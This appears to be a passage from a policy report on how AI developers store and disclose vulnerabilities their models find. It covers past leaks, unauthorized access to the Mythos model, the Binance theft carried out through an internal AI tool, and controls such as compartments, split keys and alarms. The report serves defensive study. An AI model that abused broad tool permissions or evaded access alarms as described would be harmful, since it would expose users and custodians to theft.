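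Williams began selling in 2022. According to TechCrunch's account of the court papers, Trenchant discovered a leak in October 2024, when it learned that an unauthorised broker had one of its products. The company put Williams in charge of the internal investigation. He continued selling and left the company in mid-2025.

The broker then resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to the US Treasury. The tools may also be connected to a much larger series of attacks using Coruna, a collection of iPhone exploits. Coruna uses 23 vulnerabilities and can infect an out-of-date phone when its owner opens a web page. Jacobs, in *Leaked government-grade iPhone hacking tools now used to steal crypto and data*, traces it through three sets of users in 2025. Google first saw parts of it in February, when a surveillance company's customer was using them. By July suspected Russian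 spies were using it against Ukrainians, and criminals later used it to steal cryptocurrency from visitors to Chinese-language websites.

Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*. Williams is therefore an obvious suspect, though the evidence is circumstantial. One of Trenchant's government customers could have lost the tools instead. Bug's *Ruski špijuni koristili alate američkog L3Harrisa za hakiranje iPhonea*, a Croatian account of TechCrunch's reporting, says it is still unclear how Coruna reached the Russians.

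Apple's current software blocks the Coruna flaws that researchers have identified, but people with older versions are still at risk. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) found exploits from Coruna and a second family, DarkSword, behind malicious advertisements in more than 47 countries between May and November 2026. The operators used more than 480 web domains. They had not written the exploits, so someone had passed or sold them on again.

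An outsider can do the same kind of harm more quickly. In July 2015 a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of files from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. The company learned of the theft when the files were published. They included unpatched flaws in Adobe's Flash Player, which criminals were exploiting within days.

### Defenders' bug databases

A software vendor's list of unfixed bugs is closer to what an AI developer holds, and intruders have reached at least two such lists.

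Mozilla kept its unfixed security bugs in a restricted part of Bugzilla, its bug tracker, where only privileged users could read them. One of those users had the same password on another website. An intruder got the password from a breach of that site and logged in to Bugzilla. Mozilla announced the intrusion in September 2015. It had confirmed that the intruder had access as early as September 2014 and saw signs that the access might have begun a year before that.

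The intruder opened 185 private entries, 53 of which described severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already released fixes for 43 of those, leaving ten that worked against an up-to-date copy of Firefox. Mozilla fixed most of the ten within a few weeks of the intruder gaining access to them, but one remained unfixed for 335 days. Mozilla believed that attackers used one of the flaws to collect private files from visitors to a Russian news site. It fixed that flaw in early August 2015 and the rest by the end of the month.

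Quick patching protected Firefox users from four fifths of the severe flaws the intruder read. Anthropic's list would have been far more useful to a thief, because in November 88% of the findings the company had reported still had no known patch.

In early 2013, a skilled hacking group that had also broken into Apple, Facebook and Twitter got into Microsoft's network and reached a similar database. It listed critical unfixed flaws in Windows and other products, and five former employees told Reuters in 2017 that little more than a password protected it. Microsoft announced in 2013 that intruders had infected a small number of its computers, but did not mention the database.

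Reuters did not report how long the group had access before Microsoft noticed. The former employees said Microsoft fixed the flaws within months and compared them with attacks on other organisations. It found that attackers had used some of the same flaws but concluded that the attackers could have learned of them elsewhere. Three of the former employees thought the comparison had too little data to support that conclusion.

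In June 2022 HackerOne, the platform through which curl receives reports, discovered that an employee was stealing vulnerability reports that researchers had sent to its customers. The employee, whose job involved reading these reports, copied some and submitted them to the same customers under another name to collect the rewards. The thefts began soon after the employee gained access on 4 April. On 22 June a customer complained about a threatening message, and within a day HackerOne had identified the employee and cut off access. It then dismissed the employee and told the affected customers. The customers already had the original reports, so the harm was mostly a few undeserved payments and damage to researchers' trust, but someone with the same access could have sold the reports to criminals.

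### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Since 2008, Microsoft has used its Active Protections Program to tell selected security companies about flaws shortly before releasing the patches, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. Dozens of companies, including Chinese ones, have received these warnings. Microsoft has to share details of the flaws for the programme to work, but it has limited ability to see what happens to that information afterwards.

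In one well-established leak, code that matched what Microsoft had given its partners appeared on a Chinese website in March 2012, soon after Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows' remote-access feature. In May, Microsoft expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from its partner program for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

Later cases are only suspected. In 2021 Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked details of flaws in Exchange, its email server, because attacks increased sharply between 23 February, when Microsoft warned its partners, and 2 March, when it released the patch. Some attackers had been using the flaws since January, so a leak could explain only the later increase.

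In July 2025 Bloomberg reported another investigation, this one involving SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Dustin Childs, head of the Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for vulnerability reports, said partners received warnings on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft dated the first attempts to use the flaws to 7 July, the day before its patch. Attackers broke into more than 400 organisations. The dates are suspicious, but somebody could have found the flaws independently, especially since a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a public contest in May. In August Microsoft stopped sending some partners proof-of-concept code, which suggests that it took the possibility of a leak seriously.

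### Incidents involving AI in 2026

The closest thing to a theft from an AI developer was unauthorized access to a model rather than to a list of flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to about 40 companies, but thousands of their employees probably had access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, explains that a group of users reached the model by combining the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, with a guess about where the model was. The guess drew on information about Anthropic's practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models.

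The group was still using the model when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", so it may have learned of the access from the journalists. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company had found no sign that the intrusion went beyond the contractor's systems. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for attacks. Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation.

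Nobody has reported that the group saw any of Anthropic's findings. But it could have used the model to search widely used software for flaws and build a private stockpile, and neither Anthropic nor the maintainers would have known which flaws were in it. Unlike a thief who copies a store, someone with access to the model can keep finding new flaws.

Outsiders have also entered AI companies' internal systems. In July 2026, researchers from the security company Hacktron, working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, took over employees' accounts and reached OpenAI's private code. They stopped there and reported the problem, which OpenAI fixed within 14 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. The accounts were also linked to OpenAI's email and internal messages. A company's vulnerability reports might pass through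 any of these systems, even if it keeps the main store elsewhere.

A similar test succeeded at Anthropic. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) summarises an October report that researchers at a company called Cathedral used an AI agent to get into sales, personnel and IT systems, where they could read some internal messages. Anthropic said its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that nobody had accessed its source code or models. The summary does not mention the vulnerability store.

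A leak from Microsoft revealed how many flaws the company had found, but not the flaws themselves. ProPublica obtained a recording of an internal meeting in mid-May 2026, along with documents and slides. In April alone, Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, and about 300 moderate ones were waiting until engineers had dealt with those. Microsoft would not say how many it had since fixed. The documents showed that in mid-May, most of the hundreds of serious bugs Mythos had found across products such as Teams and Microsoft 365 still had no patch.

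Those numbers are not enough to break into SharePoint, but they would help an attacker decide where to look, because they show that a model can find hundreds of serious flaws in it. The numbers also gave Microsoft's customers useful information that the company had not. ProPublica's sources revealed the size of a backlog, much as Anthropic's dashboard does, apparently without exposing any technical details.

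A holder can also choose to release its stockpile. On 27 June a researcher using the name "bikini" began publishing exploits for flaws in open-source software without telling the maintainers, and eventually released more than 30. The researcher said OpenAI's models had helped to automate the search. An analyst told Infosecurity Magazine (*Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*) that attackers were already using the most serious exploit, which affects libssh2, a library that programs use to make secure connections. Another researcher had reported the same flaw privately, but that protected nobody once "bikini" had published the exploit.

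### Who took the stores, and who noticed

| Store | Who took it | Time before the holder noticed | How the loss came to light | Whether the holder warned those who could fix the flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA tools | Unknown | Possibly very short for the firewall tools | Reportedly, an operator's admission | Microsoft, yes; the firewall makers, reportedly no |
| CIA tools | An employee | About a year | WikiLeaks' announcement | No sign of a warning to Cisco before publication |
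| Trenchant's exploits | The general manager | About two and a half years | A broker had one of the products | Not publicly known |
| Hacking Team's exploits | An outsider | Not publicly known | The hacker published them | Adobe learned from the published files |
| Mozilla's bug tracker | An outsider | About a year, perhaps two | Not publicly known | Mozilla fixed the flaws itself and told the public |
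| Microsoft's bug database | Outsiders | Not publicly known | The company's response to a wider intrusion | Microsoft fixed the flaws itself but did not tell the public |
| HackerOne's reports | An employee | Up to 80 days | A customer's complaint | Yes |

Insiders took three of these stores and outsiders took three. Seven cases are too few to show which threat is greater, and the count is skewed because thefts by insiders are more likely to become public. Prosecutors can charge an employee and describe the theft in open court, as they did with Schulte and Williams. A foreign intelligence service that breaks in from abroad will rarely face a trial.

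Each insider's access looked normal because reading the material was part of their work, or close to it. Williams was also senior enough for his company to trust him with the investigation into his own thefts. An AI developer's most experienced security researchers would be in much the same position, because the developer would ask them to find out who had leaked a flaw.

In most cases where the cause is public, the holder learned of its loss from something the thief or a buyer did. WikiLeaks and Hacking Team's intruder published what they had, HackerOne's employee threatened a customer, and one of Trenchant's products was found with a broker. Microsoft's discovery in 2013 is the main exception. Thieves who kept quiet would have gone undetected for longer, and some holders might never have found out.

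The delays are long compared with Anthropic's new 30-day target for publishing serious flaws. Even the shortest precisely dated delay, at HackerOne, gave the employee 80 days. A thief with that much time could use a flaw from the day the maintainer received the report until well after the flaw was published, and the developer would discover the theft too late to speed up the patch.

Once a holder knows that someone has stolen a flaw, warning the vendor is usually the most useful response. Microsoft's patch for EternalBlue protected everyone who installed it in the two months before WannaCry. A developer could easily follow up on flaws it had already reported by telling each maintainer to treat them as urgent. Warning maintainers about Anthropic's 28,365 candidates that nobody had reviewed or reported would be much harder. If the company could not tell which ones the thief had copied, it would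 have to either send maintainers all of them at once, including false alarms, or leave open real flaws that an attacker now knew about.

### Why the known cases understate the rate

A thief who wants to use a vulnerability has good reason to hide the theft, because the flaw loses much of its value once the software's maker learns of it. The two best-known government cases became public because somebody wanted attention. The CIA's investigators thought the agency could have missed a theft of most of the data on its specialised systems if the thief had kept quiet.

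Holders that notice a loss often don't disclose it. Microsoft's loss stayed secret for more than four years, until former employees talked to Reuters. The CIA completed its inquiry in October 2017, but the public couldn't read the report until 2020, and it might still be secret if Schulte had pleaded guilty. Prosecutors used the report as evidence in the case against him, and Senator Ron Wyden then obtained a redacted copy, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

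Vulnerabilities can leak without anyone breaking into the store. The security company Symantec found in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since at least March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group had probably captured the tools when the NSA used them in an attack, and rebuilt them from what it saw. An AI developer that doesn't attack anyone can still leak its findings by sending them to reviewers and maintainers, who may paste them into other companies' services.

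An experiment by the security company Dragos suggests how a leak through an AI service could go unnoticed. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent about two million prompts to popular AI services. Each contained unique web addresses and passwords that nobody else should have known, so any use of them would reveal a leak. Strangers visited the addresses and tried the passwords, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). A maintainer who asked such a service to explain a vulnerability report could expose the report in the same way, but would have no planted password to show that a stranger had read it.

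Rediscovery makes theft even harder to recognise. When attackers used flaws listed in Microsoft's database, the company could reason that the attackers might have found them elsewhere, and the same uncertainty applies to the SharePoint attacks of 2025. Capable AI models make independent discovery a more plausible explanation. If criminals exploited the flaw in Norvane's routers a week after an AI developer had found it, most investigators would assume that another model had found it too. They would probably be right, but the attack would look the same if someone had copied the developer's report.

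## Storing the stockpile and limiting who can read it

Because a custodian may never learn of a theft, it has to limit in advance how much any one thief could take. It can keep fewer findings, divide them up, let fewer people read them and make copying slow or easy to notice. Most of these measures take time from the people who check and report the flaws.

### What the developers have published

OpenAI has a program manager keep records, and it manages its reports to vendors through a dedicated mailing list that only certain employees can read. The reports include a proof of concept where possible, and sometimes a ready-made software environment to run it in. A mailing list is easy to set up, but it usually puts a copy of every message in every member's mailbox, so someone who broke into one mailbox could search everything its owner had received.

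The staff of Anthropic's six outside review firms also count as readers. The company has had trouble with outside staff before. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. This was probably the April intrusion that Bloomberg reported. The route stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic closed it after an outside tip.

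Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many people can read its findings, whether it encrypts them, who holds the keys, or when access expires. Neither describes offline machines, alarms or a rule for deleting old entries. In their December statement on cryptography, the companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, but they didn't explain how. Publishing some of these details, such as the names of the key holders, would help a thief. The number of readers would help a thief very little, and outsiders could use it to judge the risk.

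The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 of the RAND Corporation's five security levels. Security at that level may keep out criminals but probably not a well-resourced foreign government. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state-backed hackers. RAND's levels measure how well a company protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A vulnerability store could be better or worse protected, but the same insiders and foreign hackers would threaten it.

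Anthropic has less control over what Project Glasswing's partners find. Before May 2026, partners had to keep findings inside the programme. Quartz reported that the partners had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about becoming targets if attackers knew they were taking part. Anthropic then changed the terms to let partners decide whether to share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, maintainers, the press and the public. Partners must still follow responsible disclosure norms by allowing reasonable time for a patch and leaving out details that would help an attacker.

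Congressman Josh Gottheimer had argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others", according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*. The old contractual rule could have stopped a bank from warning a smaller bank that ran the same vulnerable software. Large American banks have since passed findings to community banks that have no access to Mythos. Without that rule, Anthropic no longer controls how many people read a partner's finding, and it may not know the number.

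### Storing less, and keeping proofs of concept apart

A custodian can limit what a thief could steal by storing less. At the recent pace of about 40 a day, counting both outside reviews and direct reports, Anthropic would need almost two years to clear its 28,365 waiting candidates, even if the models found nothing more. Many of the proofs of concept for those candidates will therefore go unread for a year or longer.

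For candidates that look minor, the custodian could keep only a short entry giving the product, the version and the suspected type of flaw. It would delete the rest and run the model again when a reviewer was free. Deleting the details would protect them from every kind of thief, including a senior insider. Rerunning the model would use more computing time, and reviewers would sometimes wait for a flaw that the model failed to find again. The custodian would need to keep all the evidence for candidates that look critical, because reviewers should reach them within days and will want to see it. The custodian could also scan new projects only as fast as reviewers and maintainers can deal with the results, although some dangerous flaws would then stay undiscovered for longer.

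For findings it keeps, the custodian can store the working proof of concept separately from the description. Anthropic already does this in the documents behind its hash commitments, which contain a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw, but only a digital fingerprint of the proof of concept. Someone who stole one of these documents would still have to build the attack, though the reproduction steps would make this easier.

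*Security bugs*, part of the documentation for the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), similarly tells people who find a bug with AI to report it publicly but not to publish the reproducer, the code that triggers it. It asks them to mention only that they have one, and maintainers can then request it privately.

If proofs of concept are stored separately from the descriptions of flaws, reviewers have to make an extra request, because they need the proof of concept to confirm a flaw and later to test the fix. Separation would stop a thief who got into a mailbox or bug tracker but lacked the skill or time to write an exploit. It would do much less against a thief with a strong AI model. Anthropic has said that Mythos could write a working exploit on its first attempt in more than 83% of cases. As other developers release similar models, a good description of a flaw will become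 almost as dangerous as the proof of concept.

### How many people can read it

Suppose each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking findings in a given year, whether through dishonesty, carelessness or a hacked computer. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of readers, so the chance of at least one leak is about 1% with ten readers and about 18% with 200. The 0.1% is an assumption, since nobody has published a measured rate, but at any rate this low, doubling the number of readers nearly doubles the risk. Six review firms with 30 analysts each would add 180 readers to those at Anthropic.

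As more reports arrive, it becomes harder to limit how many people can read them. The kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau (wtarreau, 2026) wrote in *Significant raise of reports* that the kernel's private security list used to receive two or three reports a week and was now getting five to ten a day. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

If more people need access, the custodian can still limit what each of them sees by giving every software project its own compartment, a part of the store with a separate list of people who may open it. By November Anthropic had sent reports to 680 projects. If its 4,147 confirmed but unreported findings were spread evenly over that many projects, each compartment would contain about six. Someone who took over the account of a reviewer with access to one compartment would then see only about six flaws.

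In practice, findings are spread unevenly across projects. Anthropic's dashboard already lists 13 CVEs for wolfSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections. Anthropic explained after the fix that one of them would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine. A leak of the wolfSSL compartment before the fix could have done more harm than leaks of a hundred others. The custodian should therefore give the most widely used software the shortest access lists, even though those projects often have the most findings to check.

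Compartments make it harder to notice that two reports describe the same flaw. On the Linux kernel's private list, reporters could not see what others had already sent, so maintainers spent their time sorting large numbers of duplicates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. To catch duplicates, a custodian could let two or three people see a short index of all findings, without technical details. A thief could use the index to decide where to look, so it would need its own protection.

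### Who holds the keys

Someone has to create accounts, restore backups and help reviewers who have lost a password. If one administrator can open every compartment to do this, a thief who gains that administrator's access can read the whole stockpile. The custodian can prevent this by encrypting each compartment and dividing the master key among three people so that any two of them, but no fewer, can rebuild it.

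The table compares these arrangements under the assumptions that each reviewer and key holder has a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, that leaks are independent, and that a reviewer who leaks exposes one compartment of average size.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing all 4,147 findings in a year | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 200 reviewers can read everything | 18% | 752 findings |
| 200 reviewers can each read one compartment | Negligible | 1.2 findings |
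| The same, plus one administrator with every key | 0.1% | 5.3 findings |
| The same, but with the master key divided among three people | 0.0003% | 1.2 findings |

The single administrator adds 4.1 findings to the average loss, more than three times as much as the 200 reviewers combined. Even this figure is too optimistic, because a thief who could choose a target would go after the administrator. The last row is also optimistic, because two key holders are not independent if they report to the same manager or open the same malicious email. The custodian should choose key holders from different teams or even different organisations.

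Encryption would keep someone who stole a disk or a backup, or who worked for the company that stores the files, from reading the findings, but it would not protect a finding that was open on a reviewer's computer if someone else controlled that computer. Reviewers would hardly notice the divided master key, since they would use it only when something had gone wrong. But if two of the three key holders lost their parts, the custodian could not rebuild the master key, and might lose any finding whose ordinary key was also missing.

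### Approvals and time limits

Two-person approval applies the same idea to daily work. A reviewer who wants to open a new compartment, or copy a proof of concept out of it, needs a colleague to agree. This is the control most likely to stop an insider acting alone, as the thieves at the CIA and Trenchant apparently did. If each of the outside firms' roughly 27 daily reviews needed five minutes of a colleague's attention, the approvals would take a little over two hours a day. Waiting for them would take longer, especially when the firm and the approver were in different time zones. A colleague who approved dozens of requests a day would soon stop reading them. It would be better to ask for approval once per project, and again only when someone wanted to remove a file.

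With time-limited access, a reviewer's permission ends automatically, for instance a week after it begins. This keeps unused accounts and staff who have moved to other work from retaining access. The main annoyance is that maintainers often have questions weeks after the report, so the reviewer has to request access again.

A time limit on access does little against a patient insider. Someone who handled a new project every week and copied its findings would have more than 300 after a year, without ever having more than six open at once. The custodian would need good access logs and someone to review them to catch that person.

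### Offline machines and alarms

The strictest custodians keep sensitive files on computers with no internet connection. An attacker abroad could not log in to such a machine, and malware on it would have no easy way to send files out. An insider could still carry files away on a portable drive. CIA investigators found that the agency's own staff could do this.

Triage staff would find isolation from outside networks the most burdensome control. To reproduce a flaw, they have to download the software, install the other components it needs and often consult its public documentation. They also have to send the finished report to the maintainer. Six outside firms would each need a separate set of machines. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official quoted in The Free Press Journal, considers such isolation necessary to defend AI companies better, and the article notes that such measures could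 slow the companies' work.

A more convenient version would let the machines connect only to the store and an approved copy of public software. Reviewers could then do most of their work without carrying files back and forth, and malware could not contact an attacker's server directly. Fully offline machines make more sense for a few proofs of concept, such as those for critical flaws in software that hospitals or power companies run.

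Alarms on bulk reading burden reviewers the least. If a reviewer normally opens six findings in a day, the system could freeze the account at 30 and call a security officer. This would stop an intruder in a hurry from taking most of the findings. The alarm would occasionally interrupt honest work, such as a search for duplicates, and someone would have to answer it at night. A thief who knew the limit could stay below it and, at ten findings a day, take 2,500 in 250 working days, more than half of the 4,147. Alarms therefore work best in a store that the custodian has already divided into compartments.

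### An AI assistant that can read everything

A custodian could undo all of this by giving an AI assistant access to every compartment. Reviewers would find the assistant very useful for spotting duplicates and drafting reports. The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 is a warning about the risk, although Binance was guarding money, not vulnerabilities.

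According to Binance's own report, as covered in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attackers approached an employee in September about an invented job and sent a coding assignment that infected the employee's work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' machines. On one of these they found permission to install software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a program that began emptying the wallets.

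NDTV Profit's *Binance Hack* says the attackers used the AI tool to reach the digital token that allowed the installation. The published accounts do not explain how much the tool could read or why it could affect other people's computers. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thought the tool was new but the rest of the attack was familiar, including permissions that were much too broad.

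If all 200 reviewers in the earlier example could question an assistant that read the whole store, an attacker who took over any one of their computers could ask the assistant for the other 679 compartments. The yearly chance of losing everything would go back up to 18%, and dividing the master key would not help because the assistant would already have decrypted the files.

The assistant should therefore have only the permissions of the person using it, and only for the project that person has open. A separate program could search the whole store for duplicates, as long as it reported only whether a match existed and reviewers could not use it to retrieve the matching text. There should also be separate limits on what the assistant keeps after a task.

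The Binance attackers compromised three employees' computers. The same kind of attack could defeat a two-person rule if both people approved requests on their ordinary work machines. Requiring each approver to touch a physical security key would make this harder, because a remote attacker cannot touch it.

### The argument for looser access

Each of these controls can delay a fix, which leaves users exposed for longer. If together they added an hour of work to each confirmed finding, then at 26 findings a day they would occupy more than three full-time reviewers. Delay also enlarges the stockpile, so a control meant to protect it can leave more for a thief to take. At the same rate, each extra day that findings wait adds 26 to the stockpile, about as many as four average compartments hold.

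Secrecy may also protect less than it appears to. VulnCheck found 18 published entries in Anthropic's ledger for flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, so restricting access did not help get those flaws fixed. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, wrote in May that bugs found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret" and that handling them on a private list wastes everyone's time. Coopersmith (2026) observed that the developers of several programs that look up internet addresses, including BIND and PowerDNS, seemed to have reached a similar view.

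The kernel's maintainers say that closed discussion tends to produce worse fixes, because fewer people test them and a change that breaks a legitimate use may go unnoticed. They also say their security team cannot sign non-disclosure agreements because it is not a formal body. So even if Anthropic imposed strict rules on its six contractors, it could still have no contract with the people who receive the report.

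This is a strong argument against heavy controls on minor flaws and on those that anyone with an ordinary AI tool could find. It is weaker for a flaw that only an unreleased model has found, since other people may not be able to find it for months. It also doesn't justify letting one person or one assistant read the whole store, because each maintainer needs only the findings in their own software. Compartments, a divided master key and alarms would add little delay, so a custodian could use them for everything. It could reserve repeated approvals and offline machines for the few proofs of concept that would do the most damage, and send out minor findings with almost no extra steps.

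## Keeping a record that outsiders can check

Even if a custodian adopted all of these controls, outsiders would have only its word for it. The security writer Bruce Schneier raised a similar objection in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, saying that Anthropic withheld the details of its findings and in effect asked people to trust it. But publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, so Anthropic needs a way to prove things about a finding while keeping it secret.

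Suppose criminals start breaking into Norvane's routers in September. An AI developer says its model found the flaw in March and that it told Norvane in April, but Norvane disputes both dates. The developer would have to prove that it knew about this particular flaw in March and reported it in April. Investigators looking for a leak would also ask who had read the finding, and a regulator might ask whether the developer had since quietly removed other findings. A technique called a hash commitment can prove what the developer knew and, with help from outsiders, roughly when, but it can't show who read the finding.

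### How a hash commitment works

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a document of any length into a short code, called a hash. The same document always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. The only known practical way to recover an unknown document from its hash is to guess documents and hash each guess. With a good hash function, nobody can find two different documents with the same hash.

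In March, the developer would write its report on the router, hash it and publish only the hash, which would not reveal the flaw to attackers. It would publish the report after the flaw was patched. Anyone could then hash the report and compare the result with the hash from March. A match would show that the developer had not changed the report since then.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published 15 hashes of reports and exploits that it could not yet describe, including attacks on web browsers and a way past a phone's lock screen. It promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Until then, readers know only that Anthropic had 15 files. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that a hash does not prove what is in a file, which "could be empty".

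### Anthropic's disclosure ledger

Anthropic's ledger, which went public on 22 May, applies the same method to thousands of findings. For each one, Anthropic fills in a document in JSON, a plain-text format made up of labelled fields. The fields include:

- the finding's identifier, title and type of bug;
- the project, and the version and location of the faulty code;
- when Claude discovered the flaw and when Anthropic created the record;
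- the severity according to Claude and according to the outside review firm;
- a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the problem;
- a hash of the proof of concept.

Anthropic enters "null" in any field it cannot fill or chooses not to commit. It then puts the document into a fixed, canonical form, with sorted labels, no spaces between elements, and UTF-8 encoding, because a stray space would change the hash. Finally, it runs the document through the hash function SHA-3-512, which produces a 128-character code.

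The severity ratings are part of the document, so Anthropic cannot later claim to have rated a flaw differently. If a review firm revises a rating, the public page shows the new rating next to the original.

The public sees more of each entry as the finding moves towards disclosure.

| State of the finding | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has not yet told the maintainer | The hash and a commitment date |
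| Anthropic has sent the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date |
| The disclosure window has closed | Also the identifier, project and type of bug, with a link to a page that normally includes the full document |
| Withdrawn before the details were public | The hash and commitment date, crossed out and marked as withdrawn |
| Withdrawn after the details were public | Usually everything, marked as withdrawn |
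| Found to duplicate another finding before the details were public | The hash and commitment date, marked as a duplicate |
| Found to be a duplicate after the details were public | Also the identifier and, where possible, a link to the other entry |

Anthropic promises never to remove a hash. It crosses out a mistaken advisory number but leaves it on the page, and when it fixes a mistaken patch date, it labels the change as a correction. It can cancel a publication, though, keeping the hash and identifiers but taking down the report and the underlying document. After that, only people who saved the document can still check it against the hash.

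Withdrawals make the ledger harder to check. If Anthropic edits a finding's details, the edited document gets a new hash and entry, and Anthropic marks the old entry as withdrawn. Before publication, an outsider cannot connect the two entries, so a corrected typo looks the same as a finding that Anthropic dropped.

### Checking one entry

One published entry concerns a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system that many servers run. Its page, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src* (2026), includes the full document. An outsider would check it as follows.

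1. Find the hash, which begins a70f8945, in a copy of the ledger saved before Anthropic published the details.
2. Download the document, a file called preimage.json, from the finding's page. Cryptographers call the input to a hash function its preimage.
3. Make sure the file is in canonical form. The page displays the document with line breaks and indents, so text copied from the screen would give the wrong hash.
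4. Run the file through SHA-3-512 and compare all 128 characters with the saved hash.

If the hashes match, the published report is the one that Anthropic committed to. The dates need a separate check. The page gives the commitment date as 20 March 2026, but the document contains a creation time of 14 May, so Anthropic cannot have hashed this document on 20 March. The page also lists 19 March as the date the report was sent to FreeBSD, a day before the discovery time given in the document.

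None of this suggests that Anthropic invented the finding. FreeBSD's records show that the project had the report by late March. Johnston's (2026) log entry for the fix in *rpcsec_gss* dates the repair to 24 March and names Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic as the person who reported the flaw. The technical details in Anthropic's document also appear to include the text of Carlini's email, which FreeBSD's developers could compare with the copy they received. For this finding, FreeBSD's records are better evidence of the date than the hash.

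In May, Anthropic said that the ledger allowed people to prove a finding's commitment date. The November page drops that claim and says only that readers can check the published details against the hashes. Anthropic now warns that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date when it computed or first listed the hash.

### What saved copies can prove

A hash proves that a document existed by a given date only if someone outside the company had seen the hash by then. If a reader saved the full ledger on 23 May, every document behind those hashes must have existed by then, whatever dates Anthropic gives. The reader could also check whether any of the saved hashes were missing from a later version.

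Coopersmith recorded on 23 May that the list had up to 1,611 entries. His note would help expose a large deletion, but it doesn't include the hashes, so Anthropic could have replaced one entry with another without contradicting it.

A copy of the main dashboard page would not be enough either, because it shows only the first 12 of each hash's 128 characters. Nobody could make two different reports whose full hashes match, but a dishonest custodian could make two that share the first 12 characters in about 17 million attempts, which an ordinary computer can manage quickly. The custodian could then reveal whichever report suited it.

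Outside archives already keep dated copies of some AI company documents. ConductAtlas (2026) saved two versions of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 5, each with its own hash, and counted 251 changed sentences between them. The report's changelog dates the update to 10 July, but the archive recorded the new version on 14 July. An archive therefore gives the latest possible date for a change, which may be a few days after the real one. An archive that saved the full ledger every day would provide most of the outside evidence that Anthropic's commitment dates now lack.

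### What the ledger leaves out

On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, compared with 37,966 candidates on the dashboard. Anthropic lists only findings that it has reported or plans to report. If it decided to retain a flaw for its own use or a government's, it could leave the flaw off the ledger without breaking that rule. The ledger therefore cannot show that Anthropic has retained no vulnerabilities.

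Many listed findings will also stay hidden. In November the ledger had 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries, together 28% of the total. The public sees only a hash and a date for each, except for those Anthropic marked after publishing the details. Anthropic's explanation that most were duplicates is plausible, since many copies of a model searching the same code will find the same bug, but outsiders cannot open the entries to check.

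The ledger does not record who read a finding. If a reviewer at one of the outside firms copied the FreeBSD report in March, the report's hash would be the same. The ledger also gives only Anthropic's date for sending a report. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports by November, so a second party could confirm roughly when those arrived. The other 1,452 had no reply on record.

### Whether someone could guess a hidden report

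Cryptographers usually add a salt, a long random number, to a document before hashing it. This stops an attacker from checking guesses about the contents against the public hash. The FreeBSD document has no field for a salt, and Anthropic does not list one among its standard fields.

Guessing would still be hopeless for most entries. An attacker would have to reproduce the description and technical details word for word and get the identifier and times right. The identifiers end in eight characters that seem to come from a set of 32, giving about 1.1 trillion possibilities if Anthropic chooses them at random. Even if the attacker knew the dates of discovery and of the record's creation, each time could be any of 86,400 seconds. That makes about 8 × 10²¹ combinations for each guess at the wording, and a machine testing a billion per second would need about 260,000 years to test them all.

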